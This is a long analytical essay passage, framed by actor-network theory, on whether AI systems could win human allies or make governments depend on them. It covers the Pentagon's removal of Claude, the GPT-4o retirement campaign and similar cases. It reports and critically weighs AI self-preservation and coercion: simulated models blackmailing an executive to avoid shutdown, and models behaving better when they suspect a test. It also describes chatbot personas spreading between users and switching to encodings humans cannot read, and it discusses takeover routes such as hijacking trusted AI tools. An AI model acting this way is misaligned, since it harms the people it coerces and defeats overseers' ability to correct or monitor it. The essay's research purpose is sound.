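In the persuasion experiments, the researchers chose the cause, and the model argued for it because they told it to. The model was like Latour's door-closer, a device that carries out someone else's program. To learn whether a model would seek leverage over people for its own reasons, researchers have to let the model choose its means.

In June 2025, Anthropic published a simulation in which a model managed the email of a fictional company and had instructions to advance the company's goals. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat most often, each in 96% of runs.

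This is interessement by threat, because the model used the executive's private life to come between him and his employer. The model also responded when someone tried to defeat its program, as the seat-belt engineers did.

Critics objected that the scenario contained little besides a threat and a secret, so a model trained on fiction could easily have continued the story in the way the setup suggested. Anthropic acknowledged much of this, saying that it had deliberately left the model few options besides failure and harm, and had placed the important facts conspicuously close together.

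There are reasonable replies. The models rarely resorted to blackmail when nobody planned to replace them and their goals didn't conflict with the company's, so they weren't just using any secret they came across. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then went ahead. And a scenario with few good options isn't absurd, since a widely used system will occasionally end up in one. But these replies support a narrower conclusion than the headline figure did. The test shows that models of that period could choose coercion when other ways of protecting their position were blocked, but it doesn't measure how often they would be in such a position.

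It is also unclear whether the models treated the scenario as real. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This weakens the suggestion that the model blackmailed only because it recognised the scenario as fiction. It also makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because a model may behave well when it suspects a test. By September 2025, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly ever misbehaved in tests of this kind but often remarked that it was probably in one. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour rose in some tests. The 96% figure is therefore out of date for the models developers sell, but a score near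 zero is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it appears.

The test has a more basic limitation as a study of enrollment because the executive didn't exist. A real executive might have given in, confessed to his wife, or asked a colleague to shut the model down. Blackmail fails if the victim would rather have the secret exposed than obey, and the simulation ended before anyone had to decide. The persuasion experiments measured how real people responded to an aim that researchers had chosen, whereas the model in the blackmail test chose its own method but didn't use it on a real person.

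### An experiment that would test enrollment

A better experiment would have to last long enough for people to get tired of their roles. Suppose researchers lend an AI assistant for a year to 320 small societies, such as choirs and allotment associations, to look after subscriptions, bookings and minutes. They instruct the assistant only to do this job in half of the societies, chosen at random, and also to keep the society as a customer in the rest.

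The researchers also vary how hard it is for a society to stop using the assistant. In half of the societies in each group, members can pay their subscriptions only through the assistant, and in the rest they can also pay by cash or bank transfer. This gives four groups of 80 societies, which differ in the assistant's goal and in how hard it is to leave.

To see whether people keep to a role, the researchers ask each treasurer in January to check the assistant's figures every month, and record how many are still doing so in the autumn. They could occasionally plant a small error in the accounts to distinguish treasurers who check the figures from those who just click through. In May a rival company offers every society a better assistant, makes a persuasive case for switching, and provides someone to transfer the records. This adds a competitor who argues back, which the petition experiments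 lacked.

In September each society meets to decide whether to renew. The researchers count the members who speak up for the assistant unprompted, and compare their reasons with the messages it has sent. A member who says that the bookings used to be chaos may only be reporting a fact. But if members of thirty different choirs use the same unusual phrase, they probably got it from the assistant and have become its spokesmen.

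The number of societies comes from a standard calculation. Suppose that 30% of societies would turn down the rival if the assistant only did its job, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 45%. With the usual conventions, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number they need on each side of the comparison is:

7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160

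Both comparisons use all 320 societies, since half have each kind of instruction and half have each kind of payment rule. The researchers would need about four times as many to find out whether the instruction and the payment rule strengthen each other by an amount similar to their separate effects.

If the payment rule kept societies from leaving whatever the assistant said, durable attachments would matter more than persuasion, as actor-network theorists would expect. If the instruction to keep customers made a large difference even where leaving was easy, the system's own efforts would explain more of the result. The September speeches would help to distinguish loyalty from the inconvenience of leaving, because a society can renew a contract even if every member resents it.

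None of this would show whether a model recruits people for its own purposes. To test that, the researchers could add some societies in which the assistant is not told to keep customers but learns, from an ordinary email about the accounts, that the trial will end in December. They would then watch whether it started asking members to object or made the records harder to transfer. A reviewer would have to read its messages before they were sent, to stop any blackmail from reaching a society's treasurer.

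## Users who defend or work for a chatbot

Nobody has run that trial, but OpenAI has twice taken away a chatbot that people relied on. It removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back, and removed it again in February 2026. Both times, some users campaigned to keep it. They had talked to it for months and nobody was paying them, so their behaviour is better evidence of lasting loyalty than how people behave after a 14-minute chat in an experiment. But there was no comparison group, and most of the evidence is what the campaigners chose to post.

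### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days by Wu's count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). According to the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), users flooded Sam Altman's question session on Reddit, complaining that the new model was dumber and asking for the old one. Altman soon agreed to let subscribers choose GPT-4o again, and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) says the company gave way within 24 hours.

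The campaign never won again. Its demands became more modest over the following year:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What supporters asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Its return | Access for paying users |
| September 2025 | Let another model answer in some emotional or sensitive conversations | An end to the switching | An explanation that this was a safety measure |
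| February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Continued access, or the release of its weights | No change |
| July 2026 | Kept the weights private | Their release, or at least a promise not to delete them | No reply by October |

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, so supporters who asked for the weights were asking to stop depending on OpenAI.

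The main petition began in April 2025, before the first removal, and 23,930 people had signed it by October 11, 2026. A separate petition for the weights had only 472 signatures. On February 28, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, with several hundred paper cranes.

OpenAI left GPT-4o available through its API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027. It warns website owners that their plug-ins may rely on GPT-4o's smaller version without their knowing it, so people who didn't campaign for the model may also depend on it.

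### Why the protest worked only once

The supporters' protest was dissidence against OpenAI, which wanted its customers to move on to the next model, but it also looks like loyalty to GPT-4o. The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, but it didn't delay the February retirement at all.

In August, OpenAI had taken GPT-4o away from everyone who used it, including people who had never thought about which model they were using. The removal also upset subscribers during a launch. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's way of talking.

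By February, OpenAI could answer that only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Supporters objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. They had a point, because OpenAI had made the model harder to reach before citing its low use. OpenAI had another reason to retire the model: seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations.

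Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), which is mainly about chatbot personas, puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million. On that figure, the 0.1% still choosing GPT-4o each day came to 190,000 people, about eight times as many as signed the petition. But they could reach the model only through OpenAI, which made the company the obligatory passage point. Some posted screenshots to show that they had cancelled their subscriptions, but cancelling didn't give them the model back.

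OpenAI gained something from the August protest. Free users had been getting GPT-4o by default, but after its return anyone who wanted it in ChatGPT had to pay. The campaigners also enrolled others. Their campaign began as a complaint about a missing menu option, and by July 2026 an Austrian digital rights organisation was leading a coalition for the release of the model's weights.

GPT-4o's part in the campaign is harder to establish. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a chatbot tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon apparently had a similar concern, and wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and should die soon. The warning is reasonable, and the experiments on flattery suggest how such an attachment could grow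 without the model aiming for it. But researchers would need GPT-4o's conversations with the campaigners to show that it had asked them for help, and the main studies of the campaign used only public posts.

Anthropic granted a small request from one of its models without users having to campaign for it. When the company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it interviewed the model, and its answers included a request to keep writing. A few weeks later, Anthropic gave the model a blog. The company had already promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists.

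### What the posts can show

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written from August 2025 to March 2026 by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts.

Users gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 posts, and Wu counted up to two reasons per post. Trust or a continuing relationship came up in 37% of these posts, the model's way of responding in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equal substitute in 28%. Among the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to the model.

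These figures give some idea of how many people were speaking for the model rather than for themselves. Only 12% of the posts with a demand fell into the category that covered both AI welfare and users' rights. Some people who asked for GPT-4o back may have wanted this for the model's sake, so the true share could be higher. But most of the campaign's language was that of dissatisfied customers.

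Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." That user would also have lost Rui by moving to another company's chatbot.

Lai also found the language of rights in 52% of posts that described the change with words such as "forced", compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The first group had only 31 posts, so Lai calls the result suggestive. It fits Callon's account of problematization, in which someone turns scattered troubles into one shared problem. A novelist who had lost a writing partner and a lonely person who had lost a friend could both say that OpenAI had taken away their choice.

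The hashtag limits all these findings because it selects people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. People who preferred GPT-5, never noticed the change, or had happily moved to a rival chatbot had no reason to use it. Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives, and concluded that users were questioning the replacement itself rather than asking how to complete it. That may be true of those who kept posting, but people who had found an alternative were the most likely to have stopped.

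A few people can also write many posts. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's accounts averaged nearly ten posts each. Lai included automated accounts, so people may not have written all of the posts. People also write posts for an audience, which can make grief or anger sound stronger than it is. Wu's sorting also needs more checking, because only one person recoded a sample of 200 posts by hand, and only for the reasons.

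### Personas that users passed on

Lopez's essay describes people who went further and let a chatbot fill their days. A chatbot can play a consistent character, or *persona*, with its own name and manner. Lopez found that from April 2025, users began announcing that they had "awakened" such a persona, usually in GPT-4o, and then posting on its behalf. She went through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work.

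In Lopez's typical case, the persona's writings, many about spirals and recursion, replace the user's earlier interests on the account. The user and persona then start a project together. Some pairs wrote *seeds*, prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. Others made *spores*, files describing one persona in enough detail for a different model to play it. Users also founded forums and campaigned for AI rights. In one exchange, two personas switched to an encoding that people can't easily read, and Lopez presumes that the users passing on the messages no longer knew what was in them.

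Lopez suspects that the persona, rather than the user, often led. People with very different interests posted about the same themes, and some were upset to find that others had published what they thought were their own discoveries. But most of them were using the same model, and seeds were circulating among them, so they could have arrived at the same themes without any shared purpose. In the few full transcripts she found, the user had often begun by pasting in a seed, and so had recruited the model to play the persona before the persona proposed any project.

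A commenter objected that Lopez had left out what the users believed. The commenter wrote that one could describe Christianity as a kind of text that infects people and makes them build large buildings, but this would miss the fact that Christians think it is true. Someone who believes a chatbot is a conscious being in distress has an ordinary reason to help it. Lopez replied that many users also acted from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged.

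Latour would have agreed with the commenter, at least about method. In his translation model, a message travels only because people pass it on for their own reasons, so an investigator has to find out those reasons. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, raises the separate question of what the comparison with parasites predicts, and the same question applies to actor-network theory.

Lopez is unsure whether the personas are something like friends, parasites, or a clumsy first attempt at a takeover. She thinks it most likely that the behaviour spreads mainly because it happens to be good at spreading, without anyone intending harm. She can't settle this from her evidence, because she looked for accounts that fitted a pattern and doesn't say how many there were. She lists drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors of who was affected, but she had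 no comparison group of unaffected users.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, many people in these communities grieved, and many accounts began to return to their old subjects. Lopez thinks the removal was probably the cause. If she is right, the alliance needed daily renewal, which made it more like a baboon's than a king's. But subscribers got the model back almost at once, so its absence could explain a lasting change only among people who didn't pay. Other users had spores and could continue with another model. New cases also kept appearing.

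Lopez also wonders whether GPT-4o's rescue was entirely luck, and warns that future models will know such campaigns can work. She offers no evidence that the model planned it, and most users had no access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the protest, so it couldn't have instructed them there. Models trained since then may also have learned that the next campaign failed.

### Truth Terminal

The Information reports that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer, released Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, in the spring of 2024 to post crude jokes and musings. On July 9, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

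The bot had also pitched Andreessen a digital token that people could buy only if they had interacted with the bot enough. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* quotes its reasoning that only people who wanted it to grow "would be able to sabotage me later on down the line". The restriction would have been a sensible precaution against dissent, but the bot posted so many jokes that it is hard to know whether this was a plan. Users started trying to get its attention anyway.

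That October, somebody else created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus in the bot's honour. The bot promoted it, and The Information reported that Ayrey had not prompted this. The coin's total value passed $150 million. People on X told this as the story of an AI that had made a fortune by itself. The Daily Dot quotes a widely shared post saying Andreessen had paid to help the bot "escape into the wild".

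Protos reports that Ayrey admitted the bot was only partly autonomous and often relied on human judgment. IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, quotes him saying that he managed its wallet. So the bot was in part like Petit Bertrand, the kitchen figure that seemed to turn the spit.

Several people were using the bot for their own projects. Andreessen was apparently helping to fund Ayrey's work, the coin's creator got a famous mascot, and the traders wanted the price to rise. Still, they came because of the bot's posts, and if nobody prompted it to endorse the coin, then Ayrey didn't choose the step that mattered most. The traders were probably loyal to the coin rather than the bot. If Ayrey had switched the bot off that week, they might have protested as loudly as GPT-4o's users, but they could also have sold their coins.

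### Agents that hire people

On RentAHuman, a website that was running by February 2026, an AI agent can pay people for help. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that the agent searches profiles by skill, place and price, posts a task, and pays the person afterwards. According to the site, more than 776,000 people had signed up by the summer.

There is much less evidence of work on RentAHuman than of people signing up. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found that the 12,049 shown on the site's homepage in February was best read as the total number of places for workers ever advertised, not the number of open tasks. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched RentAHuman and a similar site on May 31 and found 981 listings, all but one on RentAHuman. That is about one listing for every 800 people who had signed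 up by the summer, although a listing can have places for several workers.

The requests do differ in a way that suggests some real use by agents. YeckehZaare found that 75% of listings from accounts the site labels as agents or bots asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55% of those from accounts labelled human. Software can't easily do these things for itself. But YeckehZaare didn't study whether anyone did the work, and the labels don't show who decided to post the listings. heise online's *Rent a human* adds that some tasks were nonsense, probably meant to add to the excitement about AI agents.

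The site's advertising has changed too. An early version of the homepage read "AI needs your body", according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. By December 2026, RentAHuman was also inviting human customers to send someone to inspect a shopfront or put up a sign on a busy corner, perhaps because AI agents hadn't brought enough work.

JURIST points out that an agent on the site usually acts for a company or developer. A person who photographs a shop for an agent is therefore normally working for whoever owns the agent, and the website found the worker. If the agent disappeared, the worker would lose a customer and look for another listing.

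A power-seeking system wouldn't get much loyalty this way, but it might not need any. Someone who collects a parcel for $30 doesn't have to know what is in it, believe in the cause, or come back the next day. The system would still depend on the website, which holds the money until the job is done and could close the account.

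## Governments and infrastructure that come to depend on AI

A government that has built an AI system into its work would find it harder to replace that system than a worker on RentAHuman would find it to get another customer. The government may not know how much it relies on the system until it loses access. In 2026 the US government tested its own reliance when it ordered its armed forces to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models.

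A government can depend on AI in three different ways. Suppose a tax office has dismissed the staff who sorted taxpayers' letters and now uses an AI model instead. The office relies on AI in general, which gives the whole industry bargaining power, but any competent model would do. If the supplier also stores the letters in a format that only its own software can read, the office relies on that company, which gains bargaining power of its own. The company could still change the model overnight without anyone noticing. The third possibility is that the model might have aims of its own and work to keep its place, for instance by misfiling complaints about itself. People who fear an AI takeover are worried about a model like that.

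The tax office could find out which kind of dependence it has by changing one thing at a time. It could try a different model from the same supplier, then a different supplier, and then a week with no AI.

### The order to remove Claude

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024 through a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and the software company Palantir, and for more than a year it was the only leading model there. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million in July 2025, so Claude's rivals also had official support. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), one important reason Claude was the only one on the classified networks was that it was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Anyone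 who wanted a top model for classified work had to use Claude, which made it an obligatory passage point.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military.

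Before the talks failed, officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and also to invoke the Defense Production Act and use Claude without the company's permission. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. They do conflict as legal positions, but both make sense if the Pentagon had noticed its dependence on Claude, because a customer has most reason to fear a supplier when it can't do without the product.

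On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products over six months. As WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter followed in early March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read it more narrowly, as covering only Claude's direct use in defence contracts. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover.

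In a memo dated March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. The Pentagon had banned the products as a security risk, but it allowed that national security might require keeping them in some cases. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026).

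### How long the replacement took

Estimates of how long a replacement would take varied widely. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who admitted in February that a quick replacement would be difficult because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. The chief executive of a government contractor told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo that restarted the official 180-day deadline. It was almost identical to the first but left out the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable risk.

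| Date in 2026 | Forecast or deadline |
|---|---|
| February | Three months to regain an equally powerful tool, or possibly a year or more |
| February 27 | Six months to remove Claude, ending August 27 |
| March 6 | 180 days, ending September 2 |
| March 19 | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement for an existing system |
| April 2 | 180 days again, ending September 29 |

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The removal therefore took a little over seven months, less than six weeks beyond the first deadline. That was faster than the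 longest forecasts, perhaps because the Pentagon issues the security approvals itself and can speed them up when its leaders insist.

Most of that time went on what people had built around the model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that installing a different model was simple. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, contained many prompts and automated tasks that programmers had written with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large collections of data, and some staff went back to doing such searches by hand in Excel.

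Users' habits also tied them to Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, told Scientific American that each model fails in its own way and that users learn its faults by trial and error. After a switch, they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. This tie doesn't come from a contract or file format, and a rival supplier can't remove it by offering a better price.

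Some staff resisted the order to replace Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. Contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them put it back quickly. In actor-network theory, this was dissidence against Hegseth, and it helped Claude much as the campaign for GPT-4o had helped that model. The Pentagon's users had ordinary reasons for resisting. One contractor said the career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got operators comfortable with using AI. That complaint is as much about losing AI in general as about losing Claude.

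Claude also stayed in use during the war with Iran, after the ban. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying in March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to a replacement. The Pentagon depended on Claude during those weeks, and a less patient supplier could have exploited that.

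It is harder to say how much the military lost by switching. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to say so, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar sells the software that the new models run in.

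An anonymous official told Vincent that, at home with a paid Claude subscription, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which couldn't run agents or connect to an inbox. With Claude on the same portal, the work would presumably still have taken most of the four hours.

### Whose passage point it was

Anthropic lost the contract even though it had the only leading model on the classified networks. The Pentagon controlled permission to be on those networks, and Anthropic needed that permission more than the Pentagon needed the model. The Pentagon was also an obligatory passage point for its contractors, who had to report their use of Anthropic's products and begin phasing it out to keep their military work. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

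Hegseth made the designation under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could do this. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

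Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including two former national security advisers, supported the request. They argued that the security label was a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). On November 20, Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A win would help Anthropic with its other customers, but it would not necessarily bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

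The case therefore supports a limited claim about dependence on one company. The Pentagon needed Anthropic for some months, at some cost, before that dependence ended. Whether it also depended on a model with aims of its own is a separate question, though the Pentagon mixed the two in its argument. Michael worried that Claude might work out what its users were doing in the middle of a mission and stop. The appeals court took up the same fear, of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

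If Anthropic trains a model to refuse certain work, the company is delegating its own aim to the model, as with the narrow tunnels of the Paris métro. If Claude had refused work that Anthropic had agreed to, or had obstructed its own replacement, the Pentagon would have had evidence that the model had an aim of its own. The reports of the removal describe delays by staff, contractors and certification offices but none by Claude, which had little opportunity to cause any. Kahn says that the Pentagon used it more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and that it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

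Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, unlike the printing press and electricity, which they say mainly amplified the power of existing actors. At the Pentagon, however, Claude amplified Anthropic's power for a while, as a printing press might have done. They could answer that they mean other systems, such as those that screen job applicants and decide on loans with very little human involvement. Removing the system would be a good test there too. If a bank replaced its model and still refused the same people, the power to refuse them had belonged to the bank.

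### Bans, outages and lost skills

Researchers have measured the losses better where access to AI ended suddenly. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. In their first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also turned to tools for getting round the block, so some of the recovery may have come from people who were still using ChatGPT.

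Their later analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used many more programmers and found a less dramatic pattern. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The first figure is therefore a poor guide to how much Italy needed ChatGPT. The product was also only four months old at the time, and few firms had reorganized their work around it.

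Outages are shorter tests of dependence on AI, but they happen more often. The accounting researchers Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with fresh news. Investors were evidently using it to interpret that news. But a fall in trading isn't necessarily harmful, since some of those trades may have been foolish, and investors can usually still buy the share an hour later.

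A slower and more worrying form of dependence may develop when people lose the skill to work without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole fall. If it explains much of it, taking the AI away leaves a hospital worse off than if it had never bought it.

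An organisation in that position depends on AI in general, since any good detection system would restore the lost performance. This dependence grows with time, unlike the Italian shock, which faded within days. The Pentagon's staff could go back to Excel in 2026 because they still remembered how they used to work, but in ten years there may be nobody in the office who remembers.

### Albania's virtual minister

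An AI system's official title can suggest that a government depends on it far more than it does. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would take charge of public tenders and rid them of corruption. If every company bidding for public work needed Diella's approval, the system would be an obligatory passage point in a very lucrative business.

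The legal position was more modest, since the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. A state agency had built Diella with Microsoft's help, using OpenAI's models. In December 2025 a court put that agency's director under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging. The allegation was about people's conduct, and a bidder who wanted to influence an AI that judges tenders would likewise do best to approach whoever writes its instructions.

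From January 2025, before it became a minister, Diella helped citizens find services and documents on the government's web portal, e-Albania. The portal is a much better candidate for an obligatory passage point than the minister, because in 2022 the government closed most of the counters where people had applied for documents in person. That July, it had to take its online services down after a cyberattack, which it blamed on Iran. Albanians were thus already depending on a single piece of software several years before Diella joined the cabinet.

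If officials still decide the tenders, Rama could withdraw Diella's title without changing how they are decided. As in the imagined benefits office, Diella's power would depend on what happens to officials who overrule it.

### The theft from Binance

While the Pentagon's dispute was with a supplier that wouldn't do what its customer wanted, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had one of its own AI tools used against it in late October 2026. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation, which Futurism summarised the same month, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of the tool.

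The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI, and that the attack was new because it used the victim's AI rather than the attackers' own. In actor-network terms, Binance had already done the slow work of enrollment by making the tool part of its operations. The thieves only had to take over a tool that the company already trusted.

Machiavelli's princes faced a similar danger from their fortresses, which protected whoever was inside. An AI tool is worse in one respect, because its capture can be harder to notice than that of a fortress, which would fly a new flag. A company may keep trusting a hijacked tool for as long as its messages look normal.

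The theft is not evidence that the tool had aims of its own, so it does not support the idea of dependence on a model that does, but it does suggest how such a model might proceed. In most of the takeover stories, an AI system gains people's trust over months or years. A system that was good at hacking could skip much of that by taking control of other AI systems that people already relied on. The owners of those systems would then be defending a passage point without knowing who controlled it.

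### Several suppliers, and what they share

Competition is the best reason to think that any one model will remain replaceable, because a model that tried to make itself indispensable would have three rivals that could replace it. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon's mistake, apart from the quarrel, was to be "solely reliant on one model". Within hours of the ban OpenAI had announced a deal for the classified networks, and by the end of August Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified portal, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

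This protection is weaker when one model is far ahead. In February an official said the rivals were behind, but seven months later Michael said users preferred them. If the gap had widened instead, the Pentagon might have given Anthropic its exceptions, or Davies might have signed many exemptions.

Having several suppliers also helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose three models are each down 1% of the time, independently of one another. All three will be down together one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But suppose they also run in the same data centre, which is down 0.1% of the time. They will all be down together for almost nine hours a year, and adding a fourth or fifth model there will hardly change that.

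Defense One's account suggests that the real suppliers were more separate than this. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud and trained it on its own chips, xAI worked with Oracle and used mostly Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft. But suppliers can still share training methods, staff who move between them, and public pressure. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash, so the Pentagon again faced one of the objections raised by the supplier it had replaced.

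Competition between models may also shift the passage point to another company rather than remove it. Maven kept running after Claude was replaced, and Sankar said the change had made no difference to operations. Palantir sells this ability to replace models without disruption. It decides how each model connects to the data, and holds contracts related to Maven that could be worth more than $1 billion. When models are easier to swap, their makers can demand less, and everyone depends more on the company that swaps them.

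None of these changes tested whether the Pentagon could manage without AI. An official told Vincent that under a new rule, nobody on the team could bring a piece of work into the office without having run it through AI at least once. The rule makes AI an obligatory passage point for that office's work. The staff can use any model, so no supplier can exploit the rule alone. But if models from different companies had all picked up the same unwanted aim from similar training, every report would still go through a model with that aim, even if the staff switched models every week.
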